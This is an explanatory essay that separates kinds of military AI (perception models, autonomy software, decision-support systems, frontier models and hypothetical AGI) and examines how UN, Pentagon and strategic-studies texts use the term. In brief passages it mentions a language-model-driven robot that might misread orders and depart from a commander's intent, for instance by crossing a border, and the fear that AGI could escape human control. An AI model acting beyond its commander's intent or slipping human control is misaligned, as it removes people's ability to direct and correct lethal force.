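# "Military AI": how debates confuse sensing and targeting systems with general AI

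## What kinds of AI do armed forces use, and how do they differ?

Military AI is the use of artificial intelligence by armed forces, for work ranging from sorting drone video and steering missiles to planning strikes, scheduling repairs and answering office email. Military interest in AI dates back to at least 1956, when the US Air Force paid for the Logic Theorist, one of the first AI programs (Madhavan and Sahu, 2024, *A Survey of Military AI Technologies*). The term "AI" has never had clear limits. A glossary that Brookings (2024), a Washington research institute, published for a dialogue between US and Chinese experts repeats the Pentagon's definition of AI as the ability of machines to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence, which covers chess programs, autopilots and chatbots.

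Official plans use the word "AI" just as broadly. In January 2026 the Pentagon, now called the Department of War, announced a single AI strategy whose projects include drone swarms, software agents for battle management and a platform of text-generating models for staff, according to the department's *Release of the War Department's AI Acceleration Strategy*.

Engineers build military AI in two broad ways. In the older way, people write "if this, then that" rules themselves. In machine learning, a program derives rules from sample data. Debates about war mix together five kinds of system that span these two methods: perception models, autonomy software, decision-support systems, frontier models and a hypothetical artificial general intelligence (AGI).

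The kill chain, the military's name for the steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result, helps to place these kinds of AI. US doctrine has six steps, which Sandboxx's *What is a kill chain and why it matters for modern militaries* explains: find (identify a target from intelligence), fix (establish its coordinates), track (follow its movements), target (choose a weapon and something to launch it from), engage (strike the target) and assess (check what the strike did). *It's About Time* (Benitez, 2017) gives an example from Baghdad on 7 April 2003. At about 2 p.m. someone reported seeing Saddam Hussein, at 2:48 a bomber changed course, and by 3 its strike had left a crater.

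### Perception models

A perception model turns sensor data into labels. Its input is a photograph, a video frame or a radar image, stored as a grid of numbers. The model, now usually a neural network, passes those numbers through many layers of multiplication and addition, using weights set in training. It outputs a list of boxes, each marking part of the image, with a label such as "vehicle" and a score such as 0.8. Someone chooses a threshold, and the software shows only the boxes that score above it. A lower threshold catches more targets but also raises more false alarms.

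Developers train the model on images that people have already labelled, adjusting its weights until its labels come close to the human ones. Shelby Pierson, a former director for analysis at the US agency that studies satellite and aerial imagery, writes in *Sensing the Threat* (2026) that images of things that are not targets often matter as much as images of targets. How detailed the labels need to be depends on their use. An intelligence analyst may need only "tank", while someone choosing targets may need to tell a T-72 from a T-90. The labels also become outdated as an enemy modifies or disguises its equipment.

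The best-known example of military AI is Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 because its drones were recording more video than analysts could watch. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that the project's first working product was an algorithm that recognised objects in footage from ScanEagle reconnaissance drones. The team took it to the Middle East after six months of development.

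When a perception model mislabels an object or misses it, its confidence score can still be high. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes two experiments. In one, a change too small for people to see made software label an image of a lion as a library, though it had labelled the original correctly. In the other, researchers made images that people could not recognise as anything but that software labelled as familiar objects with over 99 per cent confidence. The networks tested date from 2014 and 2015, so the results show how such models can fail, but not how often current ones do. More recently, Pierson has complained that US intelligence has little doctrine on what an analyst should do with a confidence score.

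### Autonomy software

A machine is autonomous when it performs a task without human input at the time. A decision procedure turns sensor readings into a command to a motor, a rudder or a gun. The procedure can be very crude. SIPRI's simplest case is the landmine, which detonates if the weight on it lies between two set values.

The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that the US Navy first installed on a ship in 1980. Its control software uses radar reflections to work out whether an object is getting closer, whether its path ends at the ship, and how fast it is moving. The gun may fire if the object is on course to hit the ship and its speed is within limits that the crew can adjust. When there are several threats, guns of this type generally engage the most imminent one first. The US Navy's fact file *MK 15* gives a firing rate of 4,500 rounds a minute against missiles and aircraft, and lists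 search, detection, evaluation, tracking, engagement and kill assessment as functions that the Phalanx performs autonomously. These functions make up nearly the whole kill chain, and none of them needs machine learning, as SIPRI describes the system.

Such systems are common. SIPRI traces their operating principle to a Second World War fire-control system and counted at least 89 countries with automatic air defences. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote US policy on autonomous weapons, says about 40 militaries have autonomous weapons in an interview with Schneider, *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. The two counts probably differ because they use different definitions, since SIPRI's includes air defences in which an operator approves each launch.

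Some autonomy software does more than match conditions to actions. SIPRI's example is the Meteor air-to-air missile, whose software uses a mathematical model of the world and a numerical goal to search for the fastest and most economical route to a target that someone chose beforehand. Developers can also build a perception model into autonomy software. Horowitz describes a loitering munition, a weapon that flies to an area and searches for a target. An image classifier checks each picture for a Russian tank, and other code steers the weapon and carries out the attack when the classifier labels a picture as showing one.

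Such systems typically fail by following a rule as written in a situation its designers did not intend. A radar-homing missile flies to whatever radar its seeker detects after launch. As Horowitz points out, that radar may be on the roof of a school or hospital, and the missile would be working as designed when it struck.

### Decision-support systems

A decision-support system gathers and ranks information or options for a human decision-maker. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) note in *Stop Saying "AI"* that militaries have had these systems since the 1970s, when they ran on hand-built decision trees. The most prominent one now is the Maven Smart System, a software platform that grew out of Project Maven and is built by the data company Palantir.

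*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives enough detail to reconstruct fairly exactly how the system works. Maven takes in data from many sources, including 179 at the US command for the Middle East in 2024. Perception models find possible targets in satellite or drone video, and the platform puts a yellow box around each. After a user selects a target, a recommendation algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other assets that could strike it. The user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel, then orders the attack and watches the result on the same screen. The ranking is a separate calculation from the detection and need not involve machine learning, because a weighted sum of time, distance and fuel could produce a ranked list.

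The platform's appeal is speed. CSIS quotes an assessment of US Army exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which a targeting team of about 20 people using the platform matched the throughput of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. The comparison does not include a count of wrong targets.

A decision-support system can fail even when its output is correct, because a person may misread it. In July 1988 the Aegis combat system on the USS *Vincennes* correctly showed that an aircraft was climbing and transmitting on a civilian frequency. The crew, under stress and expecting an attack, mistook it for a descending combat aircraft and shot down Iran Air Flight 655. SIPRI cites the case to warn against treating human supervision as a guarantee. The opposite error, in which a person accepts a bad recommendation because a machine made it, is called automation bias.

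### Frontier models and AGI

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, usually a large language model that also reads images and uses tools. It takes in text, such as a question, a stack of reports or a list of detections. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model uses all the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The model is trained on web text, books, code and much else, so the same model can translate an intercepted message, summarise it and draft a reply without a separate training set for each job.

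Anthropic's model Claude did this kind of work inside the Maven Smart System, at least up to the time of the CSIS account. A former technology chief of Maven told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models can take in thousands of detections from perception models, pick out patterns over time and help analysts develop courses of action. The CSIS account relies partly on Palantir's own documents and demonstrations, so it is better evidence of what the system's functions are than of how well they perform.

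A language model becomes part of an agent when a developer lets other software execute its output, such as a search, a program or an order to a machine. In *The Risks of Integrating Generative AI into Weapon Systems*, Boulanin (2025) considers a robot that would turn a spoken instruction into executable code. He warns that a misinterpretation could lead the robot to depart from the commander's intent, for instance by crossing a border. He also points to hallucination, the model's tendency to produce false statements as fluently as true ones.

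Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that matches people across most cognitive tasks, though definitions differ. Madhavan and Sahu call it a hypothetical machine with intelligent behaviour across multiple domains, and in December 2024 they set it aside as a matter for academic discussion. Boulanin reports that some experts think the methods behind today's language models could lead to AGI. Nobody can give the steps of its computation, but in outline it would take an objective such as "keep the strait open", along with whatever information was available, and produce intelligence estimates, supply plans, legal advice and perhaps direct orders to forces. It would do the work of an entire staff, including tasks it had not been prepared for.

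### The five kinds side by side

| Kind | Breadth of task | Training data | Place in the kill chain | Where the software runs | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception model | One set of labels | Labelled images or other sensor data | Find, fix, track; sometimes assess | On the drone or munition, or on servers that receive its data | Wrong label or missed object |
| Autonomy software | One function, such as defence of a ship | None for fixed rules; labelled data for a built-in classifier | Engage; for the Phalanx, nearly every step | On the weapon or its ship, vehicle or aircraft | A rule works as written in the wrong situation |
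| Decision-support system | A family of related decisions | None for hand-written rules; past data for learned parts | Mainly target; draws on find, fix and track | Servers and staff workstations | Bad ranking, or a person who misreads or over-trusts it |
| Frontier model | Many unrelated tasks | Web text, books, code, images | Analysis and planning around find and target; much use outside the chain | Mostly data centres, over a network | Fluent false statement or misread instruction |
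| AGI (hypothetical) | Most cognitive tasks | Unknown | Potentially any step | Unknown | No record; the usual fear is loss of human control |

Each row in the table is a function, and a product can combine several of them. The Maven Smart System contains perception models, a ranking algorithm and a language model, so a statement about "Maven" can be true of one part and false of another.

### Autonomy and AI are separate properties

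The more intelligent systems in the table are not always the more independent ones. The Phalanx gun fires by itself, based on three calculations about a radar echo. Claude, a language model, can write a campaign plan but can't control any equipment unless someone connects it.

Many air-defence systems have a switch that changes their degree of autonomy without changing how they detect targets. In one mode, an operator must approve every launch. In the other, the system fires by itself while the operator watches and can call off the attack. An engineer could also replace a munition's hand-written recognition rules with a trained classifier without making the weapon any more autonomous. The group PAX, in *Increasing Complexity* (2023), treats autonomy as a function that builders can add to a tank, a ship or an aircraft. The US definition of an autonomous weapon is based on whether it can select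 and engage targets without further human intervention, and does not mention learning or intelligence.

Designers usually turn to autonomy because people can't react fast enough. For example, active protection systems shoot down rockets aimed at a tank. SIPRI cites a calculation that a system with a reaction time of 300 milliseconds can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if it was launched at least 400 metres away. With a reaction time of half a millisecond, that distance falls to about 10 metres. Because the task is simple and no crew could approve a shot in that time, the system fires without human approval.

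It is fair to object that the Phalanx may itself be AI. Horowitz calls its software "good old-fashioned AI", and it qualifies under the Pentagon's broad definition. Madhavan and Sahu observe that common usage no longer counts rule-based systems as truly AI. The word "autonomy" has a similar problem, since the Brookings glossary ties it to complex and unpredictable surroundings and calls narrower cases automation. Whatever the labels, whether a machine acts without a person is a separate question from whether it learned its behaviour from data, and military systems exist with every combination of answers.

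There can still be little difference between software that advises and software that acts. Rozouvan, in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, reports for the defence publisher Janes that parts of Palantir's software can run automatically to the point where an operator approves a target and the system connects the sensor to the weapon. Without the approval step, the same software would be an autonomous weapon system, even if no new AI were added.

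### Why one error rate does not fit all

Different kinds of military AI fail in different ways, so their failures need different measures. Suppose a detector scans 10,000 objects, 100 of which are targets. It finds 90% of the targets and wrongly flags 5% of the 9,900 other objects. It therefore raises 90 true alarms and 495 false ones, so about 15% of its 585 alarms are correct.

In general, if *p* is the share of objects that are targets, *r* the share of targets found and *f* the share of non-targets flagged, then

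share of alarms that are right = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

The result depends heavily on *p*, which is set by the place rather than the software. With 1,000 targets among the 10,000 objects, the same detector would raise 900 true alarms and 450 false ones, so two alarms in three would be right. The choice of measure matters as much. In the original case the detector classifies 9,495 of 10,000 objects correctly, so its seller could truthfully advertise 95% accuracy, even though a detector that never flagged anything would reach 99%.

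None of these figures can describe a system that writes plans, because they require a countable set of separate objects, a true answer for each one, and an output that either matches that answer or does not. A plan to move a brigade across a river has none of these. Two good plans may differ in every line, and a plan with fifty true statements may fail because of one wrong assumption about how much weight a bridge will bear. There is also no set of "non-targets" from which to calculate a false-alarm rate. Experts can grade plans, and fact-checkers can count the false claims in them, but a grade cannot be converted into a false-alarm rate. SIPRI argued in 2017 that nobody can objectively assess the outcome of a task that calls for qualitative judgement, and gave the example of the legal duty to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage. Boulanin adds that robust methods for evaluating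 the reliability of generative models were still lacking in April 2025.

How performance is measured depends on the task, though, not the kind of model. If a frontier model labels each of 10,000 pictures "tank" or "no tank", its performance is calculated in the same way as a detector's.

### The confusion

Debates about military AI become confused in two steps. People use the word "AI" for several kinds of system, then apply evidence about one kind to another. The first step is very common and often harmless. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey of public opinion in nine countries, sensibly sorts six military uses of AI by how lethal they are and how much they leave to the machine. But its item about AI systems that suggest attack options during combat could equally describe a ranking algorithm or a language model, and respondents cannot tell which is meant.

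It is a mistake to apply a conclusion about one kind of system to another just because both are called AI, without showing that both have the feature on which the conclusion depends. For example, a critic might learn that 85% of a detector's alarms were false and conclude that AI is too inaccurate to help plan a campaign. An enthusiast might note that AI has guarded warships since 1980 and conclude that a language model is ready for command work. Wood and colleagues caution that critiques of one type of system will not always transfer to others. But a finding about over-trust might well transfer, because a person may trust a ranked list too much whether a fixed formula or a language model produced it.

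## Do policy and arms-control texts use "military AI" to mean sensing and weapons?

For years, officials and diplomats discussed military AI mainly through two examples: software that finds objects in drone video, and weapons that pick their own targets. If that is all they mean by the term, their conclusions about AI as a whole rest on a small part of it. This section checks how the term is used in seven texts or sets of texts, namely US Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, the latest UN drafts on those weapons, the US-led Political Declaration on military AI, the documents of the REAIM summits, General Assembly resolution 79/239, and two reports from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. The selection is incomplete and leans towards Washington and the UN, and Chinese or Indian doctrine might give a different result.

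### Project Maven and the Geneva talks

Robert Work, then US deputy defence secretary, founded Project Maven in April 2017. Its official name, the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, could cover almost any use of computers in war, but the project began with a perception model for drone video, so people looking for an example of military AI found an image-analysis system.

The other example is the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) in Geneva, which for most of a decade was the UN's main forum for military AI. Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) set it up in 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. States concluded the CCW in 1980 to restrict weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately, and its protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers (Anews,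 *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). In *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues (2025) write that until recently multilateral discussions were limited to how AI relates to LAWS, which they call an important yet narrow field.

That is good evidence for the charge, but it comes from a weapons convention, which is a poor place to discuss supply planning or staff software. Delegates who discussed only weapons were following the agenda, so we have to look at what they wrote to tell whether they also equated AI with weapons.

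### Directive 3000.09

Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* sets out the three categories in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". An operator-supervised system can also attack by itself, but a person watches and can step in. A semi-autonomous system can engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

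Israel's Harpy drone could detect and destroy enemy radar emitters in the early 1990s, and Just Security says it is arguably an autonomous weapon under the directive. Russia's V2U, a loitering munition that Ukrainian intelligence described in 2025, reportedly uses AI to perceive and select its targets. The two weapons find their targets in quite different ways, but the definition puts them in the same class.

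The directive's examples are narrow too. The Pentagon's examples of a "specific target group" are a particular flight of enemy aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of vessels. Examples drawn only from weapons do no harm here, since the rules apply only to weapons. Just Security illustrates a different difficulty with a drone swarm that a brigade launches at a tank formation. Scouts saw the formation 20 minutes earlier, and by the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the drones may now hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. If they may, it is hard to say that a person selected those targets. If they attack unlawfully, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target is responsible. The same questions would arise whether the swarm used hand-written recognition rules or a neural network.

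Treating Directive 3000.09 as the Pentagon's AI policy causes confusion. A White House memorandum on faster military use of AI, covered on 8 June in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026), requires the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days. An order about AI is therefore being used to revise a policy about autonomy. This is sensible because designers of new autonomous weapons increasingly use trained models to recognise targets. But a directive about weapons may not cover software that plans an attack and has no weapon of its own. Scale AI uses the phrase "agentic warfare" for AI agents that plan, test and carry out actions in several steps and propose courses of action to commanders. Just Security finds it unclear where such agents would fall under the directive's definitions or policy.

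The 90 days ended in early September 2026. No revised directive appears to have become public by late November, so there is no new wording to check for mentions of general-purpose models. But the Pentagon does not always publish such changes. In April it approved a revised doctrine on how US forces choose targets without disclosing it, according to a Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

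That doctrine is a better example of loose language than the directive. Humans initiate actions now, but a new chapter on the future of targeting describes systems in which AI would initiate them and humans would monitor them. The passages Bloomberg quotes don't specify the kind of AI. A radar-guided gun that follows fixed rules, an image classifier on a drone and a language model that issues orders could all "initiate actions", and a commander would need different safeguards for each.

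A Pentagon official, responding to the report, told Bloomberg that "Department AI technologies do not autonomously select or strike targets". Under the Pentagon's broad definition of AI, that statement is false, because the definition covers the Phalanx gun, which can select and fire at targets automatically. The statement can be true only if "AI" has a newer meaning, presumably systems that learn from data, which is narrower than the official definition.

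Still, the doctrine doesn't support the charge that the Pentagon thinks of military AI only as sensors and weapons. On the day of Bloomberg's report, the department announced a decision-support network of AI agents to give commanders faster access to information.

### The Geneva text barely mentions AI

The UN experts worked from the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft that their chair revised during the talks. The December 2025 version describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as an integrated combination of weapons and technological components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator's intervention in those tasks. The term "artificial intelligence" does not appear in the draft. The closest term is "real-time machine learning", one way in which a weapon might change its own mission parameters. The draft also briefly mentions bias in data sets.

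At least part of this omission was deliberate. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports that the chair said in January 2026 that he had removed a specific reference to AI models from the passage on bias because he did not want to limit the passage to them.

The definition is clear when applied to the systems that armed forces use. It covers the Phalanx in automatic mode, unless states use the draft's option to exclude certain types of system. It also covers a loitering munition that finds tanks with an image classifier. It does not cover a platform that ranks targets and then waits for an officer to choose, or a language model that drafts a strike plan for a staff to consider. But if engineers connected that language model to an armed drone and let it pick targets and fire, the combination would be a lethal autonomous weapon system.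 The draft therefore covers general-purpose models when they control a weapon, although it does not name them.

On 4 September 2026 the group adopted its final report by consensus. According to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), the agreed description still refers to one or more weapons that can identify, select and strike a target without human intervention. An automatic UN transcript records the chair saying, shortly before the adoption, that he interpreted that paragraph of the report as applying to systems based on what they can do. The group had considered proposals to use a system's purpose or primary function instead, but had not adopted them.

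The chair's reading may make the Geneva definition differ from the American one, although their wording is similar. The Altius drone, from the US company Anduril, can complete a mission alone, but its operators reportedly make the final decision on each attack. Just Security therefore concludes that operators use the Altius as a semi-autonomous weapon, and that a weapon is autonomous partly because someone chooses to let it act alone. Under the chair's reading, the Altius would seem to count as autonomous because it can act alone, whatever its users choose.

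The chair also treated a particular formation as a specific group of targets if the personnel planning the attack had identified it themselves. A system remains within the definition if they give it only a class of target, such as tanks, and it decides which objects to attack. This distinction is tighter than the one Just Security finds in the directive, though it doesn't settle what happens when the formation scatters.

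A few provisions in the draft apply more to some kinds of technology than to others. Bias in data sets, for example, is a problem for a trained classifier but not for a gun that uses no training data. More such provisions were cut in the final days. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability among the cuts, and blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text. Explainability matters most for neural networks, because millions of learned weights are harder for an engineer to interpret than hand-written rules. The cuts therefore left the text with fewer distinctions between kinds of system.

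Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, had already found a practical reason to distinguish weapons with large learned components from simpler ones. The December draft recommends that states test weapons through realistic simulations of their use. The coalition objects that such simulations can indicate how simpler, deterministic systems will behave but could not reliably test more complex ones. So a safeguard that works for the Phalanx may not work for a weapon with a large learned component, and the group's definition does not separate the two.

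Diplomats and journalists are less precise than the drafts. In the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026, Russia's delegate argues against new restrictions on LAWS and describes them as weapon systems that use AI technologies. Some LAWS do not use AI in the modern sense, as Anews points out. The InfoCom article starts with the agreed definition of an autonomous weapon and then, under a separate heading, reports the UN human rights chief's warning that AI poses an existential risk to humanity. He was talking about the governance of AI as a whole, but a reader who skims could easily think the two topics were the same story.

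### What the November conference decided

The experts' report went to the convention's review conference, which ended early on 21 November 2026. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that members agreed to spend two years developing an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, and that the expert group may recommend whether it should be binding. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference chose the word "develop" because some delegations refused "negotiate". Most countries wanted a binding agreement, but the United States and Russia opposed one. Both governments prefer national guidelines, according to Reuters' report on the September talks, *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*.

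Press reports describe the mandate as being about weapons. The conference president expected the next two years to clarify which weapons states can prohibit and which they can only regulate. The reports do not show whether the official decision mentions general-purpose models. If the new instrument keeps the September definition, it would cover such a model only as a component of a weapon. The Red Cross, which has long asked for a treaty, might see that as a strength. In an August 2026 working paper, the ICRC (2026) called the draft characterisation workable and principled and warned states not to narrow it.

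### The texts on "AI in the military domain"

Since 2023, governments have also produced texts that start from AI rather than weapons. The Netherlands and South Korea hosted the first two summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), in 2023 and 2024. The first produced a call to action. Grand-Clément (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Beyond Weapons*, quotes its observation that militaries are increasing their use of AI "across a range of applications and contexts". The United States led a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Its title names AI and autonomy separately, which is more careful than most news coverage. Persi Paoli and colleagues credit the summits and the declaration with moving the debate beyond lethal autonomous weapons.

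In December 2024 the General Assembly followed with resolution 79/239, which Persi Paoli and colleagues call the first UN resolution on AI in the military context. It recognised a wide range of military uses and asked states for their views on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons. This is the most important evidence against the charge, because a body that took "military AI" to mean weapons would have had no reason to ask about other areas.

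The same Assembly still addresses autonomous weapons separately. In October 2026 its disarmament committee approved a resolution on them. In it, according to the Red Cross's account in Anews, 163 states called for negotiating an instrument on these weapons.

UNIDIR's two reports go into the most detail. Grand-Clément studied what AI does before anyone selects or engages a target. She identified 18 such tasks, which she calls "upstream", and grouped them under command and control, information management, logistics and training. For each, she lists what AI can do now and what experts thought fairly certain or likely by about 2035. She drew on a literature review, interviews in September 2022, an expert workshop in October 2022, and more interviews in August and September 2023.

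She chose not to define AI, explaining in a footnote that no agreed definition exists and that a prescriptive one might limit discussion. The same footnote warns that types of AI such as computer vision and natural language processing differ in their capabilities and needs. Her summary then lists challenges for AI in general, including a lack of good data and the "black box" nature of its decisions. Both are serious problems for a neural network, but they don't apply in the same way to a supply planner with hand-written rules. The report covers a wide range of uses, but a reader of the summary can't tell which challenge belongs to which kind of software.

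She also reports that experts did not expect ground-breaking revolutions in AI in the near future, "at least as regards these specific military tasks". Without that last clause, the finding would read as a United Nations institute's forecast about AI as a whole. The timing also matters because the workshop took place a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, although the later interviews came well after it.

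Persi Paoli and colleagues list six areas of application: command and control, information and intelligence, advanced autonomy, logistics, training, and other organisational support. Their report has a chapter on defining "the military domain", because countries disagree on whether policing, border control or disaster relief counts as military work, but it has no chapter on defining AI. Drawing on UNIDIR's earlier research, it concludes that AI is rapidly transforming the military domain and that the UN should host a standing process to discuss it and agree core principles. These are the broadest conclusions in the selection. A vague term does little harm to that recommendation, since diplomats in a standing forum can discuss any kind of AI, but the dispute over simulations in Geneva suggests it would do more harm to a rule on testing.

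| Text | Central term | Examples or uses | Basis | Reach of its conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Autonomous weapon system, by function | A flight of aircraft, a tank formation, a flotilla | Pentagon policy | Weapons |
| CCW draft, December 2025 | Lethal autonomous weapon system, by function | No named systems; one mention of machine learning | Talks among states; no studies cited | Weapons |
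| Political Declaration | AI and autonomy, named separately | Uses beyond autonomous weapons | Political commitment | Military use in general |
| REAIM call to action, 2023 | AI in the military domain | A range of applications and contexts | Summit statement | Military use in general |
| Resolution 79/239 | AI in the military domain | Areas other than autonomous weapons | General Assembly decision | Military use in general |
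| Grand-Clément | AI, deliberately undefined | 18 tasks before target selection | Literature, interviews, workshop | Those tasks, to about 2035 |
| Persi Paoli and colleagues | AI, with "military domain" discussed at length | Six areas, from command to office support | Earlier UNIDIR research | All military AI |

### Does "beyond weapons" correct the habit or confirm it?

If the charge is right, the texts should define AI broadly but give examples only of sensors and weapons. None of the seven clearly does this. The directive and the CCW draft have narrow subjects, and their conclusions are as narrow as their examples. The other five claim to cover military AI in general, and they discuss much more than weapons. The mismatch does appear in statements surrounding the texts, such as the Pentagon official's denial and the Russian delegate's description of LAWS.

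One could reply that the phrase "beyond weapons" is itself evidence of the habit, since writers would need it only if readers already took weapons to be the normal case. Grand-Clément even sorts military work by where it falls relative to the use of a weapon. Everything before target selection is "upstream", so a training simulator and an intelligence summary end up in one category because neither fires anything. The phrase is still in use. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a side event at the September 2026 talks with "Military AI Beyond Weapons" in its title.

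This correctly describes where the debate started, but it is a weak objection to the newer texts, because a writer who wants to change what readers picture has to begin from what they picture. Grand-Clément also had a substantive reason to measure distance from the weapon. AI in upstream tasks may be less controversial because it is less visible, which makes armed forces more likely to adopt it, and its errors can still affect who gets attacked later. She therefore wanted governments to discuss upstream and downstream uses together. This corrects the habit of using "military AI" to mean sensing and weapons, and resolution 79/239 brought the correction to the General Assembly.

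However, the correction "beyond weapons" describes only what armed forces use AI for, not what kind of AI they use. An image classifier that checks aircraft parts for cracks is a perception model with a use beyond weapons, while a language model that steers an armed drone is a general-purpose system inside a weapon. A government could answer the Assembly's request with one page on automated stock control and another on language models that draft orders, then conclude that "military AI" needs better training data. That would satisfy the resolution, but readers would still have to work out which of the two systems the conclusion was about.

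## Which systems do strategic-studies conclusions about military AI rest on?

Scholars of strategy draw larger conclusions about military AI than diplomats do. They ask whether it will shorten wars, shift the balance of power or push people out of command. Their theories rest mostly on commercial machine learning, economic theory and the history of older technologies such as electricity, rather than on the drones and automatic weapons that made up most of the diplomats' examples. They rarely rely on tests of any military system.

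### What the early works set out to cover

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Warfare* (Cummings 2017), a paper for the London institute Chatham House, draws most closely on actual machines. Cummings ranks tasks by how much uncertainty they involve, from routine skills such as holding an aircraft level, which are the easiest to automate, to expert judgement in unfamiliar situations, which is the hardest. She concludes that AI would need many years to approximate human intelligence in the fog of war, partly because sensors at the time were limited. This forecast concerns human-level intelligence, but much of the support for it comes from machines that steer and sense their surroundings, such as drones and driverless cars.

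*Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018) mainly covers advanced but narrow applications of AI. Horowitz compares AI to the combustion engine, which made many weapons possible without being one. He argues that if armed forces can easily adapt commercial AI, it will spread fast and the first country to use it will gain little; otherwise, the leaders will keep a larger advantage. The Washington think tank CNAS (2018) also specified "narrow AI", which it expected to make cyberattacks easier for people with little programming skill.

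Kenneth Payne's book *Strategy, Evolution, and War* (2018) covers both tactical AI and AGI but gives them separate chapters. So the early literature was fairly careful about its limits. But when an argument is about machine learning in general, readers can't easily see where it stops applying.

### Cheap prediction, valuable judgement

In *Prediction and Judgment*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) conclude that greater reliance on AI will make people more important in war. They lay out the reasoning step by step in an earlier Brookings essay, *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020).

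They start by dividing a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. These correspond to the four stages of what military writers call the OODA loop: observe, orient, decide, act. Prediction here means filling in missing information from the information at hand. It includes forecasting the weather, recognising a tank in a photograph, translating a sentence and choosing a move in the game of Go. Judgement means deciding what the possible outcomes are worth. In war it covers the purpose of the mission and the rules of engagement, which set out when soldiers may use force.

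Machine learning has made prediction cheaper. When the price of a good falls, demand rises for whatever people use with it, as cheaper bread raises demand for butter. Cheaper prediction therefore raises demand for data and judgement, because predictions are made from data and are useless without a reason to care about the result.

Suppose half the vehicles on a road are missile launchers and half are civilian trucks. A commander values a destroyed launcher at +10, a destroyed truck at −20 and holding fire at 0. If nobody can tell the vehicles apart, striking all of them gives an average of −5 per vehicle, so the commander does better to hold fire and score 0. With a perfect classifier, the commander can strike only the launchers and average +5. This gain requires both the classifier and the commander's values, because the classifier identifies each vehicle but doesn't determine whether destroying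 it is worthwhile.

Real classifiers are imperfect. If *p* is the probability that a vehicle is a launcher, *v* the gain from destroying a launcher and *c* the loss from destroying a truck, a strike is worth making when

*pv* > (1 − *p*)*c*, or *p* > *c* / (*v* + *c*).

With the values above, a strike is justified only if *p* exceeds two thirds, so a probability of 0.8 is enough. If the trucks may be carrying refugees and the commander sets the loss at 190, *p* must exceed 0.95, and 0.8 is no longer enough. Better software can improve *p*, but somebody has to choose *v* and *c*.

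The argument then turns to war, where both data and agreed values are scarce. Wars are rare and unlike one another, enemies falsify information, and allies disagree about what they are fighting for. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect AI to do very different things in different military jobs:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear goals** | Machines have the advantage, as in logistics and administration | Automation is risky, as when a weapon mistakes its target |
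| **Difficult judgement** | People and machines work together, as in intelligence and planning | People have the advantage, as in strategy and command |

The dangerous box, at the top right, covers machines with a precise goal and poor data. Such a machine will act on its errors, for example by firing on civilians or friendly troops. Perception models and autonomous weapons appear in this box, which is one part of a larger scheme.

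Who supplies the judgement, and when, depends on the task. If people can specify it in advance, one decision can govern thousands of cases, and power moves to the top of an organisation. The crew of a Phalanx gun does something like this by setting the speed limits within which the gun may fire. If circumstances vary too much, people must judge each case as it arises, and decisions move down the ranks. In medicine, some diagnoses lead straight to a treatment, while treatment for diabetes or depression varies widely between patients. According to the essay, war is likely to resemble treating diabetes more often, so a junior soldier would have to grasp the local politics, assess whether a prediction came from reliable data, and perhaps reprogram the system.

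The last step in Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument is that an enemy facing good predictions has good reason to make them less reliable or harder to act on, by corrupting training data, spreading disinformation or splitting an alliance over what counts as a legitimate target. They therefore expect wars with AI to drag on with ambiguous results, whereas many other writers expect automation to make war faster and more decisive.

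### How well the evidence supports the argument

The support for the essay's argument comes from economics, commercial successes and military history. According to the essay, industrial machines automated movement and firepower, computers then automated data collection, and AI is now automating interpretation. Each change relieved people of one task but created more work elsewhere. Guided bombs, for instance, let smaller forces hit targets precisely but required more complex command and control. The pattern is plausible, but there are only three episodes, and the third is still under way.

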